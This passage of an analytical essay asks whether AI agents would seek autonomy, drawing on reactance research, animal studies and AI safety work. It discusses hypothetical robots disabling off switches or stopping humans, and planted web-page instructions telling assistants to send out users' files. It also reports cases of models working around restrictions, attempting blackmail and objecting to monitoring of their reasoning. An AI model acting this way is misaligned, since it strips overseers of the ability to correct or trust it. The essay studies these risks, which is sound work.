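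Compared with students who read only about the experts, those who thought the change was certain liked lower speed limits more, and those who thought it depended on a vote liked them somewhat less. Both effects came from students who drove often, among whom the standardised effects were 0.41 when the change was certain and −0.40 when it was uncertain.

These students might have been judging the policy itself, since a law that still faces a vote may have sensible opponents. To check this, the researchers ran a second study in which 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Participants who read that a US ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than those who read about India did. Participants who read that a US ban was only likely said it mattered more than those who read about India did. The information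 about the ban was the same for both countries, so participants were responding to the prospect of losing their own freedom.

A ban that is certain to take effect removes more than one that is only likely to, so reactance cannot simply be proportional to the expected loss. It seems to depend on whether resisting could work. Most of the accounts predict this, because there is no point in defending an option that is already gone, opposing a chief whom nobody else will oppose, or getting angry at an obstacle that will not move.

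This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that anger commits people to refusing even when refusing hurts them. If people give in whenever a restriction looks final, a bully can get his way by making every demand look final. Perhaps people respond differently to a neighbour's restriction than to a government's, since one driver's stubbornness will not deter a government from making laws. An experiment could test this by having another participant impose the same restriction, sometimes as a final decision and sometimes as a proposal.

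Resistance may also require some thought. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies if nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or if they noticed it but were mentally occupied. This is hard to reconcile with a fast, automatic alarm. It is more consistent with the slower reaction to the landlord who explained himself than with the immediate reaction to the one who hung up.

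### Mice that switch off the wheel

All these experiments involved modern humans, so they cannot show how old the drive is, but evidence from other animals can help. In 1967 the biologist Lee Kavanau described captive white-footed mice that could start and stop a motor-driven running wheel. The mice often started the wheel themselves, but when the experimenter started it, they switched it off. Kavanau thought they were counteracting changes they had not made.

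The last common ancestor of mice and humans probably lived more than 60 million years ago. If both species inherited a tendency to undo imposed changes from it, the tendency is far older than egalitarian bands. That would support the view that band life built on an existing drive, perhaps by adding a sensitivity to insults and rank that mice don't need. Mice and humans could also have evolved similar behaviour separately, but pigeons and monkeys prefer to have a further choice, which suggests that something like this tendency is widespread.

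However, the mice may not have been resisting anyone. A mouse that starts the wheel presumably wants to run at that moment, while the experimenter may start it when the mouse is tired or eating. Switching the wheel off would then be ordinary self-regulation. A motor that starts without warning may also frighten a mouse, regardless of what started it.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by starting the wheel just as the mouse reaches for the switch. A mouse that only wanted to run would run, while one that objected to the change itself would turn the wheel off and perhaps start it again. To test whether mice, like people, care who or what imposes a change, researchers could also compare a wheel started by a visible handler with one started by a timer. If the mice responded the same way to both, sensitivity to who imposes a restriction probably evolved after the liking for control.

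## Which functions recur for an engineered agent

Mice and people may have inherited a liking for control from a common ancestor, but a machine has no ancestors to inherit it from. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2019) gave this as a reason not to fear that machines will want to rule. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because clever primates gained rank and had more offspring, but that intelligence is only a means to an end and does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in close groups without clear hierarchies. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which artificial systems never went through.

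The *Scientific American* article is about the desire to dominate others. An animal can lack that desire and still want to direct itself. Orangutans, for example, live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance, but a caged orangutan presumably still wants to get out. An agent with no instincts may also resist a restriction because it interferes with a task.

### Fetching the coffee

The usual reply to Zador and LeCun is instrumental convergence, which implies that even a parcel robot would work around a locked door. Steve Omohundro applied the idea to self-preservation in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in general form in 2012. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that even a robot that doesn't care whether it lives or dies must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the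 example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which Russell argued about this with LeCun and Zador after their article appeared. Russell imagined a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere, even if the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

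LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the coffee and the human switches it off one time in a hundred. Pressing the button to stop the human raises the expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so any penalty above 0.01 is enough to prevent it. But this works only if the designers anticipate the button. If there are ten ways to stop the human and they penalise nine, the robot will use the tenth. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that people should want to avoid that too.

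LeCun also thought people could correct bad objectives when problems appeared, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell saw the same episode as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both may be right, but people can correct a system's objective only if the system doesn't prevent them.

LeCun also argued that the robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives, after which anyone can turn it off. Unlike the teenager who wouldn't wash the dishes, the robot resists only what would keep it from delivering the coffee. But this is less reassuring for long tasks. Apollo Research, which studies and tests AI systems, notes that an agent working on research for weeks or months gains far more from accumulating resources than one with a 20-minute coding task.

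### Three end states

Alexander Turner often agreed with Russell, but wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the exchange. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the argument precise by proving a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

A simple example of the theorem is an agent that must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to shutdown, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose state A or state B. The agent then stays in whichever end state it reaches. Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal, so we give each of the three end states a random reward, drawn independently from the same range. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right branch is best two times in three. If the junction led to nine states instead of two, the right branch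 would be best nine times in ten.

The result doesn't depend on the range of rewards. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these, so the agent should go right in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove something similar for any environment in which one branch contains a copy of the other plus other options. The agent does have to care about where it ends up, because an agent that considers only its next step is as likely to go left as right.

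They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they measure like this:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here R is a possible reward function, V* is the most reward the agent could expect to collect starting from state s, and γ determines how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and converts the rest to an average per step. It then averages over all possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. The junction has a power of 0.67 because the agent can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 0.67.

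This closely resembles Kreps's formula for a preference for flexibility, with goals in place of tastes. But the person in Kreps's theorem doesn't yet know what they will want, whereas in Turner's case the observer is uncertain about the agent's goal and the agent may not be. An agent whose goal is to reach A goes right because A is there, and it would not object if someone blocked the way to B. In Shin and Ariely's computer game, it would let the doors it didn't need disappear.

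The theorem therefore gives many agents a reason to avoid shutdown, but not to care about options they won't use. Option value in the forager's sense recurs only if the agent itself has something to learn before it chooses. For example, a delivery robot that doesn't know tomorrow's addresses has a good reason to keep both corridors clear. Such uncertainty is likely to be common, since people build general-purpose systems for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

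The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad object that training does not pick goals at random. Engineers choose what to reward and test the result, so if they train an agent to stop when told, shutdown is no longer one of three outcomes the agent is equally likely to favour. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem concerns optimal policies, and leave extending it to the policies that real systems learn for future work.

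Experiments support the objection. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The agents' behavior there depended on which features had stood out during training. So their goals were not random, but this is only partly reassuring because a feature that stands out is not necessarily the one the designers had in mind.

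The objection also doesn't show that trained agents will favour staying on less often than the theorem suggests. A system that is switched off can't do most of the tasks that engineers reward, so training on tasks alone could favour staying on more often than two times in three. Training that also rewards stopping on request could favour it much less often.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues looked for a goal that would keep a robot from disabling its off switch. In their game, the robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain whether the act is good.

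Suppose the act is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it gains 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and if it switches itself off, it gains 0. If it defers to a human who always decides correctly, it gains 10 when the act is good and loses nothing when it is bad, so deferring is worth 6 on average. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 0.4.

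The limit of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of doing harm if it acts. When gains and losses are the same size, the robot should therefore defer whenever the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. The table shows how this depends on the robot's confidence.

| Chance that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
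| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is sure of itself gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If so, deferring on serious decisions is safer than the table suggests.

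Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the robot believes the act has a 95 per cent chance of being good, but the true chance is 60 per cent. If the human is wrong one time in ten, the robot will act at once, because it expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring. Acting will actually yield 2 on average, while deferring would yield 5.

The game also reverses the case of the neighbour and the fallen tree, in which people mind the neighbour more. The robot should welcome interference from a sensible human, because it is evidence of whether the robot's act is good. It should try to avoid being struck by lightning, which provides no such evidence. The result differs from the neighbour case because the robot and the human want the same thing. Trivers's theory gives children a similar reason to accept most of what their parents teach, since parents and children share most of their interests.

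The conclusion therefore depends on the robot's goal. The coffee robot's goal is to get coffee whether or not that is good for anyone, so a human reaching for the switch gives it no information relevant to that goal. It would have the same reason to stop the human as to shelter from lightning, since either could keep it from getting the coffee.

### Hostile text

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across text from people whose interests conflict with those of its user. For example, a stranger might put a sentence on a web page telling any AI assistant that reads it to send them its user's files. The agent faces this problem even without an evolutionary history, because both premises of the defence account also hold here: interests differ, and trying to influence the agent takes little effort.

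In the coercion game, people gained protection from a reputation for refusing only if demanders could recognise refusers very reliably. Copies of the same model behave more alike than different people do, so a manipulator who has tried one copy knows roughly what the others will do. This makes it easier for a model to become known for refusing. But a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, and the manipulator may be able to practise on a private copy first.

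General resistance to instructions would be a poor defence against planted ones. Suppose an assistant receives 990 instructions from its user, each worth 1 if it obeys, and 10 planted instructions that would each do 50 units of harm. Obeying everything is worth 990 − 500 = 490, and refusing everything is worth 0. In the earlier example, people refused eight in ten harmful instructions and one in ten harmless ones because they reacted to pressure. An assistant with the same refusal rates would get 891 − 100 = 791.

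But pressure may be a poor sign of harm, since strangers can write politely and busy users are often blunt. If pressure were unrelated to harm and led the assistant to refuse a tenth of planted instructions and a tenth of its user's, the result would be 441, which is worse than obeying everything. The assistant would do better to check where an instruction came from and whether that person has any authority over it, which is closer to epistemic vigilance than to reactance. If it caught nine in ten planted instructions this way and mistakenly refused only one in a hundred from its user, the result would be about 930.

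Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that training does not automatically produce selective trust. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint supposedly from another person, and varied how often the hint was right. They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they agreed with the hint. They then tested whether changing a wrong hint would change the model's answer.

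When the hints in training were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. When the hints were right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong hint. At both 75 and 90 per cent, two of three runs did. A model trained without hints learned to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly, so the arithmetic was within the model's ability.

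The gullible models resemble Simon's docile people, for whom trust usually works and checking takes effort. They also show a danger of training agents only among honest people. An assistant that has seen only helpful documents may have learned that documents are helpful. But the experiment used a very small model with an obvious shortcut, and some runs under the same conditions did not produce gullible models.

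It may be possible to train for better judgment directly. OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A model can be firm in this way without disliking instructions, since it can resist a stranger's pressure because it is trying to do what its user needs.

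### What training spreads

Zador and LeCun are right that artificial systems did not go through natural selection, but training is a kind of selection too. A model produces many answers, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely in future. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in any trait follows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe biological evolution:

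$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The first term is positive if answers with the trait become more likely relative to answers without it. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer, and is zero for traits judged from the text alone.

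For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks and ignores a restriction in 20 of them. Of those 20 attempts, 15 succeed, compared with 35 of the other 80. A training step makes each successful attempt 10 per cent more likely and each failure 10 per cent less likely. The share of attempts that ignore a restriction then rises from 20 to 21 per cent, because 15 × 1.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 21, even though the training rewarded only success. If ignoring restrictions had not made success more likely, the share would have stayed at 20 per cent.

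Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In the experiment with hints, the equation accounted for the models' growing gullibility almost exactly. But it explains changes only after they happen, because the link between a trait and success can change as training continues. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use such measurements to check whether resistance to restrictions is spreading, and then change whatever rewards it.

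A model can learn to work around restrictions without acquiring a drive for autonomy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, worked around restrictions. An agent that does this to finish a task may be treating the restriction as an obstacle, as the by-product view would predict. To show a separate drive, it would have to resist restrictions that don't affect the task.

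More varied training may spread a different trait. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which an AI can learn either habits that work in one kind of task or a general strategy of working out what earns reward and doing that. The general strategy works in every task, so training becomes more likely to favor it as the tasks become more diverse. An agent like this might resist its user when the user's wishes conflicted with whatever was grading its work, but it would be trying to satisfy the grader rather than to gain autonomy.

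Evidence that this happens in large models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training, taught each version that its grader and another authority wanted different things, and tested which one it would try to please. They found signs that reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to please the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

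Selection can also act only on behaviour that already occurs, so if a model never ignores restrictions, training cannot make that behaviour more common, however useful it would be. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how the strategies a model starts with affect the ones it ends up with. Language models start with patterns from human writing, and Gulf News reports that Anthropic traced one model's attempts at blackmail to stories about AI that wants to preserve itself. A model can therefore acquire a drive from human writing that then becomes more common because it is useful in training, which makes the drive's origin harder to identify.

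### Competition between agents

Agents that compete with each other could face a version of the pressure that Zador and LeCun thought engineered agents had escaped. Suppose a company runs three versions of an assistant on a shared computer and makes more copies of the versions that finish more work. Each finishes four tasks a day. If one takes computer time from another, it finishes six and the other finishes two. If the company makes copies in proportion to tasks finished, the first version's share of the copies rises from a third to a half. If copies are proportional to the square of tasks finished, as when β is 2 in Gavrilets's model, its share rises to 64 per cent.

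Selection would then favour both taking others' computer time and guarding one's own. But the company loses nothing by stopping the thief, since the total is still 12 tasks a day. Like the rank and file in one of Boehm's bands, the company can remove a bully, but it doesn't risk being killed for doing so. Domination would spread mainly where people judged each agent only by its own results and didn't notice how it got them.

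Which functions recur for an engineered agent depends mostly on who decides which agents get copied. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Humans chose which foxes bred, so a fox that resisted handling left no offspring. If people similarly keep the agents that accept correction and discard the others, selection should work against resistance to people, though it may also have unexpected side effects, as it did in the foxes.

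*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a model of this kind of selection. It concerns a lineage, meaning all the deployed copies of an agent, which must choose between a task and some other objective. People reward one choice or the other in each generation, and the copies that make the wrong choice disappear. Suppose the alternative to finishing a job is stopping to ask permission, and people reward finishing in 80 per cent of generations and asking in the rest. If every copy always finishes, the lineage dies out the first time people want it to ask. If a share f of the copies finish, the lineage's long-run growth depends on:

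$$0.8\log f+0.2\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when f is 0.8, so the most successful lineage asks permission one time in five, as often as people reward it. Selection by users would preserve some deference even if they usually wanted the job done without questions. It would also reproduce their mistakes. If users grew tired of questions and rewarded asking only one time in a hundred, agents would almost stop asking.

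Selection could favour resisting people if agents spread without anyone choosing to copy them, because avoiding human control would then be as useful to them as avoiding predators is to mice. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI capable of evolving could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Computer viruses, for example, can be hard to get rid of even though they aren't intelligent.

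An agent could also come to want survival, in the looser sense of staying deployed, while people still controlled its copying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers AI systems that want to be deployed, regardless of reward. Even without a dislike of taking orders, such an agent would have a motive to obey while obedience kept it in use, and to resist if it expected people to replace it.

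None of this fully recreates the human situation. Foragers could leave a camp, find allies and ambush a bully, which made resistance more worthwhile. An agent that cannot leave its computer or find allies would usually gain nothing by defying the people who run it. If large teams of agents could communicate privately and support each other, they would have allies, one of the conditions that favoured resistance in foraging bands.

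### Learning under supervision

Like a potter, an engineered agent that learns by experiment has reason to choose its own tests, since a few well-chosen ones can replace hundreds of random ones. Agents can also learn to explore without being specifically told to. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied simple artificial agents that had to find food and survive in a simulated world. The agents developed structured ways of exploring and remembered where they had found food, much as insects and rodents do.

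Choosing tests doesn't require freedom from authority, though. Suppose a supervisor forbids a laboratory robot to try any mixture above 60 per cent because it might explode. The robot can still choose freely below that limit. If the cut-off is there, six tests can find it to within one percentage point, because halving the range six times leaves 60/64 of a point. If the cut-off is above 60, the robot will learn only that, and the supervisor can decide whether finding out more is worth the risk. Fighting the restriction would not be a good way for the robot to learn about mixtures.

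Artificial agents also have less need than people to make every choice themselves. A robot can receive a complete record of another robot's results, and developers can often copy the trained system itself. Von Hippel's argument that people know best what they are good at is somewhat weaker when developers can give 50 copies of an agent 50 different jobs and compare the results.

When an agent is unsure what people want, the need to learn is even a reason to defer to them. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether its action was good, and it may have no other safe way to find out. A robot that disabled the switch would lose this information.

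Supervision can still make an agent learn less, as it did for the children who were taught to make a toy squeak and then missed its other functions. An agent that only copies demonstrations might never discover anything its teachers didn't show it. But its supervisor can solve this by telling it to explore. A child might enjoy exploring less if ordered to do it, whereas a robot would learn the same things either way.

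## Autonomy-seeking kept or copied after its function is gone

A robot that gains nothing from autonomy could still have a drive for it if that drive was copied from people. Engineers train language models on human writing, and some researchers study how to build machines that learn the way brains do. Either method could copy reactance into an agent that never meets the bullies and manipulators who may have made it useful. Similarly, animals often keep a behaviour long after the danger it protected them from has gone.

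### Squirrels without snakes

Relaxed selection occurs when a change in the environment weakens or removes a pressure that used to maintain a trait. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews what happens to such traits afterwards. For example, California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it, but they have lost nearly all their resistance to its venom. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about 3 million years, have lost both defences and look calm when they inspect a rattlesnake.

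A trait tends to disappear quickly if it does harm. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide because of an altered enzyme that works less well in their nervous systems, and where nobody sprays, they are often worse off than other mosquitoes. Cavefish lost their eyes partly because a genetic signal that makes eyes degenerate also produces more taste buds, which may help them find food in the dark.

Other traits survive because they have a second use. Some bushcrickets reproduce without mating and no longer need to hear a partner's song, but they may still listen for bats. A useless trait can also survive because it shares genes or development with a useful one. Lahti and colleagues call this "buttressing pleiotropy" and expect it to be common in behaviour, since many behaviours depend on the same nerves and hormones. However, they knew of no direct demonstration in a natural population.

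Finally, a trait can persist because it does little harm, especially if animals express it only when something triggers it. Moose that grow up without predators are less vigilant than other moose, but mothers who lose calves to returning wolves quickly become vigilant. Selection has little chance to remove a response that an animal never makes. Lahti and colleagues give this as one reason useless behaviour often outlasts useless body parts.

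Reactance also needs a trigger, so it could outlast its function by a long time. Suppose a hot temper no longer does any good, and people who have it leave a fraction s fewer offspring than people who don't. If they pass it on to all their children, the share p of people with the temper after t generations follows from:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1-s)^t$$

If 99 per cent of people start with the temper and its disadvantage, s, is 1 per cent, the share falls to 44 per cent after 480 generations, or about 12,000 years. If only one hot-tempered person in a hundred ever gets into a situation that sets the temper off, the average disadvantage is 0.01 per cent, and 99 per cent of people still have the temper after 12,000 years.

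Human reactance may still serve its function, because people still meet bullies. Similarly, in tammar wallabies, a single remaining predator can be enough to maintain defences against predators in general. An artificial agent that got its reactance from people would be a clearer case of a drive without its function.

### Foxes on farms

Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes show that a trait can change much faster when people select against it than when the animals merely stop needing it. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the foxes' ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years before the experiment began, yet most of the animals still reacted to people with fear, aggression or both. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that foxes could breed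 only if they behaved affectionately towards a human, for example by whining and wagging their tails. About 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females bred in each generation. Several generations later, the foxes were eager for human contact.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, shows why such strict selection works quickly. R is the average change per generation, S is how far the chosen parents are from the average, and h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males are about 2.06 standard deviations above average and the tamest 20 per cent of females about 1.40, so S is the mean of the two, 1.73. Assuming h² is 0.3, tameness would rise by 0.52 standard deviations per generation. After six generations, the average fox would be tamer than 999 in 1,000 of the original population.

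The real foxes may have been partly domesticated before the experiment began. *Fear and Foxes* reports that some of their ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada and had already bred in captivity. Lord and colleagues, whose criticism appears in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, objected that the experiment began with a few unusually friendly animals, and that these founders already had some of the features, such as unusual coats or ears, that biologists later credited to selection for tameness. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding these features in the founders is not evidence against a link between domestication and appearance.

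The dispute is mainly about the foxes' appearance and casts less doubt on the change in their behaviour. But even a very tame fox may still want to direct its own actions. The experimenters chose foxes for their reaction to people and did not test whether they minded being caged. Developers who reward an AI system for being pleasant to users could likewise change its manner without changing what it does when restricted.

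### Human writing as a source

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it written by people. To predict a story about a teenager whose father shouts at them to do the dishes, the model has to learn that the teenager may refuse. Knowing this does not make the model resent orders, just as a novelist can write about a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. But the model also produces its own replies from what it learned, including how people react to being ordered about.

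Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful assistant. A drive learned from human writing could disappear or persist during this training, as useless traits in animals can. Training might remove it because defiant answers get low ratings, or preserve it because it helps the model refuse harmful requests. It might also survive because nothing in training triggers it.

Language models' statements about themselves have changed along with their training. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* describes 2022 work in which Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models strongly endorsed statements such as "I am phenomenally conscious". Models with no assistant training showed the same tendency more weakly. Training assistants to deny having inner states has since become standard. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) asked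 models with up to 70 billion parameters about 50 questions on consciousness and experience, and checked their answers against their internal activity. The models consistently denied being sentient.

A model's description of itself is weak evidence about its drives, because developers can reverse that description. The description may still influence the model's stated preferences.

### Models that claim to be conscious

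Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, describe an experiment by Chua and colleagues that tested this. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, further on 600 short examples in which an AI says that it is conscious and has feelings. They then asked it about 20 subjects that the examples never mentioned. The retrained model sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown. It also objected to people monitoring its reasoning and said it wanted lasting memory and more autonomy.

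The preferences also affected some of its actions. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a plan for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added clauses to protect those systems' privacy. But it acted on its preferences only when invited to, kept helping with tasks it said it disliked, and did not sabotage any. The effects were weaker in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.0 showed a similar pattern without extra training, though it talked less about autonomy.

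Role-play could explain much of this. Human writing contains many conscious characters who want freedom and privacy, and many arguments that a conscious machine would deserve them. A model that has learned to call itself conscious may fill in the rest of the character. Telling the ordinary GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious produced stronger effects than the extra training did. In an informal check, a critic asked the ordinary model how good or bad various ways of treating a conscious AI would be. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the retrained model's preferences, so most of the pattern seems to have been in GPT-4.1 already, as opinions about conscious machines in general.

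A model that consistently plays a character who guards its privacy will write the same clauses into the plan as one that really wants privacy. But a role should be easier to change than a real want. If adding a sentence to the instructions makes the preference vanish, calling it a drive is misleading.

Models can also express rebellion for reasons that have little to do with orders. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who designed images to make models' responses as negative as possible. After seeing such images, a model asked for a haiku wrote about chaos and rebellion. Gloom and rebellion often occur together in human writing, so a model that writes gloomily may also write about rebellion, even if nobody has restricted it.

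Some requests for autonomy may instead arise because autonomy would help the model do its task. Ishikawa and colleagues cite work that explains models' tendency to avoid shutdown in this way, much as Russell did with the coffee robot. This explanation fits GPT-4.1's new opinions less well than role-play does, because the model did not need private reasoning or lasting memory to answer the researchers' questions.

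Developers also study what their models choose to do. Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models at Anthropic, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that Claude shows a strong aversion to harmful tasks and a preference for helpful work. These patterns in its choices are not a preference for autonomy. An assistant that likes to be helpful will usually welcome instructions, and one that refuses to help with a crime is objecting to the crime rather than to being told what to do.

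A better test would resemble Munuera's experiment with the images. Researchers could offer a model two equally difficult questions and let it pick one or have the user pick, deducting slightly from its score if it picks. A model that only maximized its score would leave the choice to the user, so one that kept picking despite the deduction, across many wordings and without any mention of consciousness or freedom, would show something like the human preference.

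### Do language models show reactance?

Assistants often have the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In a standard test by Sharma and colleagues, a model answers a question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers found sycophancy in several leading assistants and traced it partly to human raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs. Human writing contains both flattery and rebellion, and this evidence suggests that assistant training has favoured flattery.

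Ishikawa and colleagues tried to train five small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to sound more human. They wrote 100 questions in ten categories, including the desire for self-preservation, resistance to change, and independence. One question was, "Do you think it's essential to do certain things on your own?" Each model answered 90 of the questions repeatedly, and a copy of the original model graded how human the answers sounded. Training then made the more human-sounding answers more likely. For comparison, the researchers trained another version of each model with the grades reversed, so that it became more machine-like.

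The human-like models resisted sycophancy better on questions that invite it, but they did worse on a test of truthful answering. A model that talks about having a will of its own may therefore also be somewhat harder to pressure. The researchers compared the human-like models with the machine-like ones, not with the original models, so the difference could mean that human-like training made models more independent or that machine-like training made them more compliant.

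Robustness also differs from reactance. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when the user gives no opinion. The table uses invented figures to show how many it might answer correctly when the user insists on an answer.

| Type of model | User gives no opinion | User insists on the right answer | User insists on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 70 | 85 | 50 |
| Independent | 70 | 70 | 70 |
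| Reactant | 70 | 55 | 80 |

An independent model and a reactant one both look good when the user is wrong, but only the reactant one abandons correct answers in order to disagree when the user is right. Researchers could also vary the tone, as Sensenig and Brehm did with their polite and bossy notes. If a model abandoned Paris more often after "the answer is Paris, and you will agree with me" than after "I think it's Paris", the result would resemble the boomerang effect at Duke.

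Researchers have begun to connect such tests with reactance theory. *BeliefScope* (2026), a paper on whether language models change their beliefs in response to evidence or pressure, cites Brehm's 1966 book. The closest result so far is in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), which found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to mention it. People have a similar problem when they try not to think of a white bear.

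The study traced the model's use of the forbidden word, which resembles reactance, to a simpler mechanism. The instruction contains the forbidden word. Early layers of the network suppress that word, while a small group of components in the middle layers amplifies it, especially when other text intervenes. Distracting text on a related subject made the effect strongest, and simple repetition suppressed the word best. A wish to restore a lost freedom would not obviously depend on the subject of the distracting text. It should depend on how forceful the instruction is, so a polite request not to mention bears should backfire less than an order. If both backfire equally, the cause is probably the word "bear" in the instruction rather than resistance to authority.

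### Choosing a machine's drives

A machine could also get human drives from a copy of the brain's motivational system. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, studies how to make this safe in what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). Such a system could handle the full range of intellectual work and would learn by methods similar to the brain's. Nobody has publicly described how to build one, and Byrnes's proposals assume that somebody eventually will.

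Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system, which starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering system, which sets the learning system's goals and rewards. In the *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes compares innate drives, such as those that make eating when hungry good and pain bad, to the reward function that programmers write for an artificial agent. He argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives.

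If so, the designers of a brain-like AGI would choose its drives. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* describes two approaches, in which designers either decide exactly what the machine should try to do or give it human-like social instincts and let it develop its own goals. Byrnes explores the second in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he describes four social rewards.

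| Reward | What feels good | Byrnes's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend's pleasure | Keep |
| Approval | A friend's good opinion of oneself | Keep |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy's suffering | Leave out |
| Provocation | An enemy's anger at oneself | Leave out |

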